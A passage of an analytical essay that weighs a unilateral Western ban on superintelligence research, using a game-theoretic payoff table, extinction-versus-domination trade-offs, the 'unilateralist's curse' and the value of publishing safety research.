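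The zero in the table, the payoff for a country that holds back while its rival races, looks too low by the paper's own reasoning. If the racer probably can't dominate the other country, the one holding back has less to fear, so its payoff should rise when the racer's falls. If it rose above 1, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced. The paper makes part of this point in a footnote, which says that losing the race would be much less horrifying without a decisive advantage. Someone who agrees with Bessent would keep the zero and reject the ban.

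The answer also depends on how human extinction compares with domination by a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be substantially worse, which would make mutual racing less attractive than their table suggests. Officials may disagree. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War attitude of "better dead than Red" could lead governments to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

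Even people who fear losing control of superintelligence more than they fear China have a serious reason to object to a one-sided ban. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines what happens to everyone. A Western ban would remove developers who test for dangerous behaviour and leave development to Chinese laboratories, which seem to study such behaviour less. The first superintelligence would probably arrive later, but its developer might be less careful.

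The West could reduce this risk by continuing safety research on models the ban still allows and publishing the results. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because it didn't want Soviet weapons to go off by accident. Chinese companies already expect to build on American safety work, according to Chorzempa, so they might well use the published research. But nobody can be sure that research on weaker systems would be enough to control a superintelligence.

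A one-sided ban also could not hold off superintelligence forever. In the model, the follower eventually overtakes the leader as long as *a* is above zero, and then keeps extending its lead. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would also weaken the West's advantage in chips. The longer the ban lasted, the more its value would depend on how the West had used the time.
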